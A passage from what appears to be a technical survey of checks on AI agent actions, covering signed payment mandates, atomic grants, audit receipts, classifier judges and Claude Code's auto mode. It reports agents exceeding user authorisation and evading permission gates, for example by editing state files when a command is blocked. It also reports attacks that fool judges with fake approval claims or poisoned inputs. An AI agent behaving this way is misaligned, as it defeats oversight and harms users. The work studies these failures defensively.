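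Zhou's rule caps each sub-agent's rate limit at its parent's but doesn't cap the sub-agents' combined rate, so an agent allowed 20 requests an hour could create five sub-agents that together make 100 an hour.

In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, Zhou's system detected all seven attack scenarios and raised no false alarms. Nine other attacks appeared only in automated tests of individual components, and the system could trace three kinds of attack on an agent's behaviour only after they had happened. None of the four phases checks a payment's account number, so an agent with the right tools and a valid certificate could still pay account 7742. The firm also needs the signed approval for invoice 4471.

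### Signed mandates for purchases

The best-known industry version of these ideas is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent shop for a user. Google introduced it in 2025 and published version 0.2 in April 2026. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this version works.

AP2 uses two signed records. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised the payment. (The first version used other names, and IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes its "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

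Suppose a user wants to buy office chairs and is present throughout. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final offer. AP2 puts the hash of that signed offer in both the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. The user then reviews and approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The company that manages the user's payment methods verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this checkout. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate against the offer it signed. If someone attaches the Payment Mandate to a different basket, the hashes don't match and the payment fails.

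Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy after the user has left, for example when a limited product goes on sale overnight. The user first approves "open" mandates that set constraints, such as a maximum price, and contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a basket that meets the constraints, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its private key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the signature matches the public key in the open mandates and that the purchase meets the constraints.

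The agent holds a signing key here, but the user has authorized it to sign only within the open mandates. Its signature doesn't show that the user saw the basket. For example, a constraint of "office chairs, up to €500" would let the agent buy an uncomfortable chair for €499.

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of installation. They found no complete public installation to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks on it covering all eight. The mandates protect a transaction's details after signing, but not the product listings, tool results and messages from other agents that shape it beforehand. An attacker can therefore manipulate what the agent reads so that it produces a validly signed mandate for the wrong purchase. The researchers conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a transaction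 matches what the user intended.

AP2 may still change considerably. Google has handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop both AP2 and a related Mastercard framework for recording what users approved.

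### Proving compliance without revealing the details

If the seller can read the maximum price in a mandate, the seller has a reason to charge the full amount. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, suggests that the agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the price is within the user's signed limit without revealing the limit. Acharya analysed the idea only in theory.

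Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define such a proof for authorisation in general. The agent sends the gate a public statement

*x* = (*id*, *h*<sub>q</sub>, *h*<sub>c</sub>, *p*, *n*, *t*),

which contains the agent's public identifier, the hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, a one-time number and a time. The agent keeps private the request itself, the context, its secret key and any confidential attributes, such as the user's spending limit. The proof shows that the agent has private information that meets four conditions:

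- The secret key belongs to the identifier *id*.
- The private request matches the hash *h*<sub>q</sub>.
- The private context matches the hash *h*<sub>c</sub>.
- The request, context and attributes satisfy policy *p*.

Each condition prevents a different misuse. Without the second, for example, an agent could obtain a proof for a harmless request and use it for a different one. The gate verifies the proof and separately checks that the one-time number is unused and the time is recent.

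The researchers built a prototype of part of this design. Its rules form an arithmetic circuit of 531 constraints, which are equations that the private values must satisfy. On a desktop computer, preparing the private values took 62 milliseconds on average, creating the proof took 352, and verifying it took 309. Each proof was 805 bytes.

Each proof takes about 0.72 seconds in total. An agent that needed a separate proof for each of 20 tool calls would spend about 14.5 seconds on them. The prototype uses a single proof for the whole plan, which is faster, but something else then has to ensure that the agent follows the plan. The measured times are averages of 20 runs, each including software startup, so a permanently running service would probably be faster. For comparison, Zhou reports 97 microseconds for verifying an ordinary certificate and 13.8 milliseconds for a version that can hide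 the agent's list of tools.

The prototype does not yet include the context, and its policy is built into the circuit, so changing the form of a rule means recompiling the circuit. The researchers also list matching the plan to its hash as one of the conditions. They use the standard hash function SHA-256, which usually takes tens of thousands of constraints to compute inside such a circuit. The prototype's circuit has only 531 constraints, so the prototype presumably computes the hash outside it. If so, the proof alone doesn't show that the public hash was computed from the plan that passed the policy.

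For invoice 4471, a zero-knowledge proof would add overhead for little benefit. The firm runs both the agent and the gate, so it doesn't need to hide its payment limit from itself. The technique makes more sense between companies, where a buyer's agent has to show that a purchase is authorised without disclosing the budget.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key approved a particular text, and that nobody has altered the text since. If the key belongs to the user and nobody has stolen it, this is strong evidence that the user approved the payment. If the key belongs to a policy engine, the signature proves only that the action passed the engine's rules. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that a proof can be valid even when the policy behind it is wrong. For instance, if someone mistypes the payment limit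 and sets it too high, the gate will sign payments that are too large, and those signatures will pass every later check.

The signature also doesn't prove that the signer understood the text. In one of Algithami's examples, the description for the user is of a deposit of 1,000 USDC, a digital dollar. The amount for the software is 100,000,000 of USDC's smallest units, which is only 100 USDC, at a million units each. The intent's hash would cover both values, so a policy engine could validly sign them together. AP2's trusted surface has to display a mandate accurately, which should prevent such a mismatch, but it can't ensure that the user reads the mandate.

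A signature also does not prove that the approval was obtained honestly. If a fraudster has tricked the user into approving a payment to the account ending 7742, the gate signs the hash of that payment, and every check at the payment service succeeds.

Signatures are more useful after something has gone wrong. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how the parties can use signed mandates as evidence in a dispute. If a merchant charged for a basket other than the one the user approved, the mandates would show it. But a user deceived by a false product listing would have signed the same mandate as one who chose the product freely, so the signature cannot settle that dispute. An investigator would also need a record of what the agent read and what the user saw before approving.

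## From approval to effect: single use, changed conditions and revocation

The gate signs an approval on Wednesday to pay invoice 4471 on Thursday. Overnight, the fraud team might freeze the supplier's account in the firm's register, the finance department might lower the payment cap to €1,500, or the user might withdraw the approval because the goods are faulty. The signature stays valid in all three cases because it shows only that the gate approved this payment on Wednesday. The payment service therefore has to check the conditions again on Thursday, and something can still change between that check and the payment. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

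### How one approval can pay twice

The approval for invoice 4471 contains a one-time number, and the payment service refuses any number it has already accepted. But suppose the service runs on two servers that share a list of used numbers, and the harness resends the request because the first reply was slow.

| Step | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the number: unused | |
| 2 | | Looks up the number: unused |
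| 3 | Pays €1,840 | |
| 4 | | Pays €1,840 |
| 5 | Adds the number to the list | Adds the number to the list |

Both lookups were correct when the servers made them, yet the supplier receives €3,680. The daily limit can fail in the same way. If the supplier has already received €3,740 that day, each of two simultaneous €1,200 payments appears to bring the total to €4,940, so both pass and the real total becomes €6,140.

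### Why a later check does not close the gap

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives an example with a shared ledger. A policy engine confirms that the balance covers an agent's transfer, but another transaction reduces the balance before the money moves. Fernandez, who also designed ACP, calls a system "split" if it decides and acts in separate steps. For a frozen supplier account, the sequence is:

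1. In state *s*<sub>1</sub>, the account is active and the gate allows the payment.
2. The fraud team freezes the account, which changes the state to *s*<sub>2</sub>.
3. The service makes the payment in state *s*<sub>2</sub>, relying on the decision from *s*<sub>1</sub>.

The gate gave the right answer for *s*<sub>1</sub>, so better rules would not help. More data would not help either, since the data can change after the gate reads it. Checking again just before paying shortens the gap, but the new check and the payment are still separate steps.

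In an atomic system, a single step determines both the decision *d* and the resulting state *s*′ for an action *a*:

*F*(*s*, *a*) = (*d*, *s*′).

No other program can change the state partway through. If the account is frozen first, the system refuses the payment; otherwise, the payment goes through while the account is still active.

Fernandez proves that a split system cannot guarantee that every action is permissible at the moment it runs if other programs can change the relevant state at any time. The proof is the three-step sequence above. It requires an action that is allowed in some state but that an outside change to that state can make impermissible. The published assumptions don't require the same action to meet both conditions, but this is easy to fix, and any realistic payment system has an action that meets both.

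The theorem is also close to being true by definition. A firm could close the gap by locking the supplier's record before the check and releasing it after the payment, but Fernandez would then classify the system as atomic. His account of what the lock must cover is more useful. A database transaction can guarantee that the ledger records a payment completely or not at all, but this doesn't close the gap if the policy check took place before the transaction began.

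He classifies several widely used tools as split because they return a decision and leave other software to act on it. These include the policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar and Amazon's access-control service. An administrator could revoke an agent's editing role just after such a check, and the edit would still go through. A firm can keep using these tools if the software that calls them prevents the relevant state from changing until the action has run.

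The requirement still applies when a person approves the payment. If a clerk approves it at 10:00 and the service pays at 10:30, the approval is based on information that is half an hour old. Fernandez shows that when the system acts on the approval, it must check the payment against the current state in the same step as making the payment.

### From decision to grant in EBL-Core

Wu and colleagues make this single step a requirement of EBL-Core, their specification for the execution boundary. Applied to invoice 4471, it has four stages:

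1. **Decision.** A deterministic check compares the finished payment with the intent object, the policies and the required evidence. It returns "allow" or "deny", a reason, and a derivation, which is a record of the reasoning that another program can verify.
2. **Release contract.** The system combines the decision with hashes of the payment, evidence and other inputs, the policy versions, and a period of validity.
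3. **Grant.** If the contract passes verification and the decision is "allow", a separate component may issue a grant for this one payment. The grant starts in the state ISSUED.
4. **Redemption.** When the payment service tries to use the grant, it checks the current conditions. If they hold, it makes the payment and changes the grant to CONSUMED in the same step.

An unused grant can also become EXPIRED when its time runs out, or REVOKED when someone withdraws it. A grant that is CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED cannot return to ISSUED.

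The release contract records a decision and its conditions, but permission to pay comes from a separate grant, so holding a copy of the contract does not authorize anyone to pay. The two are separate partly because the system can also create contracts for refusals, so that auditors can examine them. EBL-Core explicitly prohibits issuing a grant from a "deny" contract, a check missing from Algithami's published list for signed policy decisions. The separation also lets the firm send contracts to its auditors without giving them spending authority, and revoke a grant without altering the record of why the gate allowed the payment.

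### Evidence that does not count

A policy may require evidence before a payment, such as proof that the supplier is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that the right people have approved. EBL-Core gives each requirement one of five statuses:

| Status | Example for invoice 4471 |
|---|---|
| VALID | A current register entry lists the supplier as approved |
| UNKNOWN | The system cannot determine whether an entry satisfies the rule |
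| MISSING | There is no register entry |
| EXPIRED | The entry is from last year and the policy requires one from this month |
| CONFLICT | One register lists the supplier as approved and another as frozen |

Evidence satisfies a requirement only if its status is VALID, and the gate refuses the payment under any of the other four statuses. If missing evidence counted as valid, an attacker could get a payment through by making the register unavailable. If conflicting evidence counted, a fraudster would need to corrupt only one of two registers. Keeping the four statuses separate helps staff fix the problem, since they need to renew an expired entry but investigate a conflict. The gate may not repair the evidence itself and carry on with the old decision, because new evidence requires a new decision.

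An entry can meet every requirement for VALID and still contain the wrong account number, and Wu and colleagues say that their specification cannot detect a dishonest source.

### Redeeming and revoking the grant

At redemption, the service verifies the release contract and its "allow" decision, and confirms that the grant is still in the state ISSUED. The payment must have the same hash as the approved one, and the time must fall within the validity period. Both policies must still permit the payment, and all required evidence must still be valid. The policy versions and the recorded context, such as the account balance, must be identical to those at the time of the gate's decision.

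These rules stop the payment if the finance department lowers the cap to €1,500 overnight. They also stop it if the new cap is €1,900, which would still allow €1,840, because any change of policy version requires a new decision. The context rule could cause more trouble. In Wu and colleagues' worked example, a transfer of 7,500 USDC, the context includes the account's exact balance and a version number for the ledger, so any other payment from that account would presumably invalidate the grant. A busy firm would have to choose the recorded context carefully or repeat many decisions.

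Redemption, expiry and revocation all act on the same record of the grant's state, and only the first to change it takes effect. If the user revokes the grant before the service redeems it, no payment goes out. If the service redeems it first, revocation has no effect, and the firm has to ask the bank to return the money. The shared record also prevents double payment. When two copies of the request arrive together, only one can change the grant from ISSUED to CONSUMED, and the other fails because the grant is already consumed.

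The single step is easiest when the grant and the money are in the same database, but the money for invoice 4471 is at a bank. If the payment service marks the grant as consumed and crashes before paying, the supplier goes unpaid. If it pays first and crashes before updating the grant, a retry could pay the supplier twice. Marking the grant first is safer because the firm can correct a missed payment more easily than recover an extra one, but neither order meets EBL-Core's requirement. The firm needs the bank's help. For example, the bank could refuse a second transfer with the same grant number. Even that would not stop a payment if the fraud team froze the supplier in the firm's own register just after the final check.

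### What the EBL-Core tests found

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, wrote a small test version in Python for financial transfers. It produced the expected decision and reason for all 34 static test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct results. It also gave the specified result in another 15 checks, which covered the lifecycle and deliberate changes, such as altering the contract or trying to use an expired grant.

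Each of 100 trials included 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant. Exactly one request succeeded in each trial, and it produced exactly one test effect. Another 100 trials each paired a request to revoke a grant with a simultaneous request to redeem it. Every trial ended in a single valid state, and no effect followed a revocation.

The researchers don't claim that their system is ready for production or secure enough for deployment. All the grants were in one program's memory, where a lock let only one request proceed at a time, so the tests don't cover the harder case of separate computers that lose contact during a payment. The program that made decisions and the program that verified them also shared code for hashing and canonical forms, so a mistake in that code could have affected both. Comparing the two programs was still useful during development, when they gave different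 reasons for rejecting an action with an empty target. This exposed an ambiguity that the researchers then fixed.

### Permission for an agent that runs for months

A single-use grant suits one invoice, but an agent that makes payments every month also needs a longer-lasting permission. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose two levels of delegation in a system called AgentBound. The owner signs a standing delegation that sets the agent's maximum authority, its schedule and a final expiry date. The agent cannot use this delegation to act. At the start of each cycle, the system fetches the owner's current rules and then uses the standing delegation to create a short-lived task delegation.

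If the owner tightens the rules in March, the April payment run uses the new version, and nobody has to authorise the agent again. If the owner revokes the standing delegation, the system cannot create another task delegation. The design is less clear about changes during a cycle, because each task delegation refers to the rules that applied when the cycle began. A firm that wants revocation to stop a payment run halfway through should also check before every payment whether the standing delegation has been revoked.

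### Actions that take time

The service can check a bank transfer and send it almost at once, but a robot arm may take 30 seconds to move an object, and a person may walk into its path after ten. An atomic check at the start cannot detect someone who arrives later. Revoking an EBL-Core grant would not stop the arm either if starting the movement had already consumed the grant. The system has to keep checking during the movement and be able to interrupt it.

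*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that fetches an object from a workspace it shares with people. Before the robot moves, the gate reduces its gripping force and speed. A separate monitor tracks the robot's sensors and progress. If someone comes too close, the monitor pauses the robot and alerts a human supervisor, and the robot resumes once the person who came too close has left. The system can also stop the task, return the robot to an earlier safe state or hand over control. The right response depends on the situation, because an arm that lets go of a heavy object could cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent.

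Qin and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. Monitoring reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued after conditions had become unsafe from 100% to 22.2%. The monitor detected 61.3% of violations that arose during execution, while systems that checked only before execution detected none.

The 61.3% says little about how well a real monitor would work, because the researchers chose the detection probabilities themselves. They set them at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for four equally common environments, which gives an average of 60%. They attribute the small excess to violations that the monitor missed at first and caught later. If each check detects a violation with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of detecting it within *k* checks is

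1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *s* = 0.6, three checks would catch about 94% of violations. But real failures are often related, since a camera blocked at one check will probably still be blocked at the next. The robot also keeps moving between checks.

Some software actions also take time. An agent deleting 10,000 files could work in batches of 100, with a new check before each batch. Revoking approval partway through would then save the remaining files.

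### Receipts that outsiders can replay

If someone later questions the payment of invoice 4471, the firm needs to show why the gate allowed it. For each decision, AgentBound creates a receipt containing the action, references to the exact rules in force, the separate judgements, the final outcome and two signatures. The agent signs first, and the AgentBound service then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature.

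The judgements come from three sources: the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's rules, and a description of the action's effects provided by the website or service that will carry it out. The most restrictive judgement prevails. In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the receipt shows that the launch needs human approval.

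An outside auditor can replay the decision by verifying the signatures, fetching the old versions of the rules and running the check again. This requires the firm to keep every old version and to record all the facts the decision relied on. If the decision depended on the supplier's total for the day and the receipt omits that total, the auditor cannot reproduce the decision. Kaul and colleagues have specified a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

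Replay also requires the auditor to see the rules and the details of the payment. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) instead proposes attaching a certificate to the action. This certificate could be a zero-knowledge proof that the action meets an agreed policy.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) extends the record beyond the decision to include the action's outcome. The software checks an action, opens a record for it, notes the assumptions behind it, waits for any required approval and then adds the outcome. A blocked payment also gets a record, marked as proof of non-execution. Replaying the record recalculates the result and flags missing evidence, a changed record, a different policy or a substantially different risk assessment.

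In the record, Wang also labels each approval by whether it could block the action in advance and which system controlled it. The labels are needed because some agent platforms let outside software pause an action before it takes effect, while others only report it afterwards. A log might contain "approved" in both cases, even though an approval that arrives after a payment has gone through cannot stop it.

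In a test with 24 scenarios on four kinds of platform, all 96 records were ready for replay, but on average they contained only 51.6% of the expected receipts from the different stages of execution. Wang attributes this to including platforms that provide little information or report only afterwards. An auditor may therefore be able to reproduce a decision without a full account of what happened next. The scenarios are not public, so outsiders cannot check these figures.

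### Using a receipt in a dispute

Suppose the supplier complains that the €1,840 never arrived, while the user insists they withdrew the approval on Wednesday evening. Some of the resulting questions can be answered from the receipts, but the rest require other evidence.

| Question | What the receipt can show | What else the parties need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the firm's rules allow the payment? | Yes or no, if the auditor can replay the decision | The old rules and all recorded inputs |
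| Did the user withdraw approval in time? | Not from a receipt made when the gate decided | The order of revocation and redemption in the grant's record |
| Did the money arrive? | At most, that the firm's software reported a payment | The bank's records |
| Was the supplier's register entry correct? | Only which entry the gate used | Confirmation from the supplier |
| Did the agent pay by another route? | Nothing about routes that bypass the gate | Bank statements and a search for other credentials |

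The last row also limits what a proof of non-execution can establish, which is only that the gate blocked one particular request.

AgentBound's two signatures offer less protection against the firm itself. If the firm controls both the agent's key and the service's key, it could create a false receipt after the dispute begins and sign it with both. Kaul and colleagues assume that the keys are secure and that receipts go into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The supplier would have more reason to trust that log if an independent company kept it, or at least received each receipt's hash on the day of the payment.

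## When the check needs judgement: classifiers and human approval

The checks on invoice 4471 compare recorded values, such as an account number, an amount and a date. Suppose the assistant also answers suppliers' emails, and the firm forbids it to send confidential data to outsiders. A supplier asks about next year's prices, and the assistant drafts the reply "We could go up to €2,100." This discloses the firm's negotiating limit, but the reply contains nothing that a fixed rule could use to identify it as confidential. A rule against all euro amounts would catch it, but would also catch ordinary replies that state an invoice amount.

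The firm needs a judge, meaning a fallible model or person that decides whether an action is acceptable. Ray gives a similar example, a ban on emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the list, but recognising personal data in free text takes judgement. Software developers have the same difficulty with the security rules they write for Claude Code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) notes that a permission pattern can block a command or a file path but cannot inspect content, so it cannot express "never commit secrets". An automated count found that built-in controls covered 16.6% of developers' security rules, and human labelling suggested that the true figure was lower.

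### Misses and false blocks

A judge misses when it lets a harmful action through, and makes a false block when it refuses a harmless one. Many automatic judges give each action a score, and the gate blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks.

Suppose a judge can tell only whether an email contains no figures, one figure or a whole price list. The frequencies here are made up:

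| The email contains | Share of harmful emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 10% | 80% |
| One figure | 30% | 15% |
| A price list | 60% | 5% |

If the gate blocks only price lists, it misses 40% of harmful emails and blocks 5% of harmless ones. If it also blocks emails with one figure, misses fall to 10% and false blocks rise to 20%. Blocking price lists and a random half of the one-figure emails gives 25% misses and 12.5% false blocks. No other rule blocks fewer harmless emails at the same miss rates, because the gate first blocks the kinds of email with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless. To eliminate misses, it would have to block every email.

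In general, let *I* be the information the judge has before the action. The lowest possible rate of false blocks, if the judge may miss at most a share *β* of harmful actions, is

roc<sub>I</sub>(*β*) = min P(block | harmless), subject to P(allow | harmful) ≤ *β*.

The minimum covers every rule that uses *I*, including partly random ones. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to show that no rule, group of judges or additional software can beat this frontier with the same information. A second model that rereads the email may correct an error in the first reading, but it cannot distinguish two emails that look identical to it. A list of the prices the firm has already published would add information and could lower the frontier.

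Ray also tried to set thresholds for 23 judge models that scored 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. With a target of missing at most 5% of attacks, every judge had to block everything. With a target of 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks. The small sample explains much of this. Ray set each threshold on half the data, and 17 or 18 harmful examples are too few for his method to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a judge that gets all of them right. A firm that wants a guaranteed miss rate needs many harmful examples, which are hard to obtain when harm is rare.

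### How a refusal changes the next proposal

The frontier applies to one decision at a time, but an agent usually continues after a refusal. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them and whose actions the judge scores equally well. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The firm cannot detect this difference from recordings made without a gate, however many it collects.

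Ray then ran a small agent on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls and lowered task completion from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, an improvement that could be due to chance.

He also compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. If the paired runs were otherwise identical, the refusals must have led the agent to take different actions that let the attacks work. Refusals can also help, as when Palumbo and colleagues' agents responded to one by obtaining the missing approval. Because refusals can change what the agent does next, the firm has to test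 it with the gate on.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic described auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second model replaces the person who would otherwise approve each consequential action. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command that deletes those matching a pattern. Auto mode handles a proposed action in up to four steps:

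1. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code applies the user's permission rules and a built-in list of tools that change nothing, such as file search. Listed tools run immediately. Auto mode sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one permitting every Python command.
2. **Project edits.** The agent may change files inside the project without further review, because version control lets the user inspect and reverse those changes.
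3. **Fast filter.** A model reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower review.** If the filter flags the action, the model receives the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The deletion reaches the slower review, which should block it because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the command would permanently destroy work.

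The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. Ray's tests support this caution. Adding a short claim of administrator approval to the text under review raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

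Removing this material also removes evidence the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. This produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds what looks like a planted instruction, it adds a warning for the agent but doesn't remove the text.

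### What the first error rates imply

Anthropic's first results came from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data.

| Stage | False blocks, real tool calls | Misses, real overreaching | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
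| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The full system would block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions and let 3 or 4 of the dangerous ones through. The fast filter alone would let only 1 or 2 through but would block about 848 harmless actions. Adding the slower review therefore prevents about 800 mistaken blocks but lets roughly two more dangerous actions through. Only about 17 of the full system's 57 blocks would be correct, because dangerous actions are so rare in this example.

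The risk adds up over a long session. If a share *q* of actions is dangerous, the classifier misses a share *β* of those, and each case is independent, Ray's formula for the chance of at least one miss in *H* actions is

1 − (1 − *qβ*)<sup>*H*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.2%, *β* = 17% and 500 actions, the chance is about 16%. The formula also assumes that refusals don't affect later proposals.

The 17% is based on 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

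In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

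### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 server-administration requests that left the target, extent or risk of the action unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all the agents' changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. A better classifier would not fix this failure of complete mediation.

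Even on the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the permissible ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between these figures and Anthropic's to the different workload. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their figures don't predict error rates in everyday use. But firms most need good judgement when requests are ambiguous.

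*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the text of a command does not reveal the harm it does. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes, so the same command could delete the source code. The paper introduces 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command damages files, each matched with a safe version that has the same request and command but harmless underlying code.

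With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the safe twins. When the researchers gave their own judge the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. As Ray's frontier would suggest, it mostly blocked more commands whether or not the task was dangerous, because it had little basis for distinguishing a dangerous task from its twin.

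Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the judge a summary of which files changed, which protected files the command read and which network connections it attempted. The judge then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. When a model instead predicted a command's effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

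Wu, Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so these tests do not measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Their comparison within Claude Code was still fair, because they kept the same models when they replaced the built-in classifier with Caper. The change lowered harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a more varied set of 682 tasks, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. No attacker in the tests knew about Caper, and a malicious program could do nothing harmful until it had left the isolated copy. The method also can't help with a bank transfer, because nobody can try one and then undo it.

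### How well people review

A firm could send every doubtful action to a person instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well that works. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

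Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests they see too often. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster and checking less from the start.

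Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 20 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. The planted commands are much stronger evidence, because approving them was always wrong. Users may reject plans more often because a plan is easier to understand than a command, or because they prefer a different approach.

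An independent survey supports the finding that people often approve without looking. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers who use coding agents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the survey doesn't show how many harmful actions these people let through.

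Human approval fails partly because of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer has to assess both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task. Both are harder to judge when the prompt shows only the command.

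### How far to trust the comparison

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss as noise, but Anthropic sells the classifier and paid for the study, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose if a command deleted everything, so they might have checked commands less carefully than developers whose own work was at risk. But knowing that they were being evaluated might also have made them more careful than usual.

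The study also didn't measure how often the judge blocked safe commands. A judge that refused everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The false-block rate of 0.4% from March suggests that auto mode doesn't refuse everything, but it comes from an earlier version and different actions. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how auto mode would handle ambiguous requests like those in the test by Ji and colleagues.

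Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial test environment, but users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

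Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already studied some of the attacks counted in this figure, but on a separate set it never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed.

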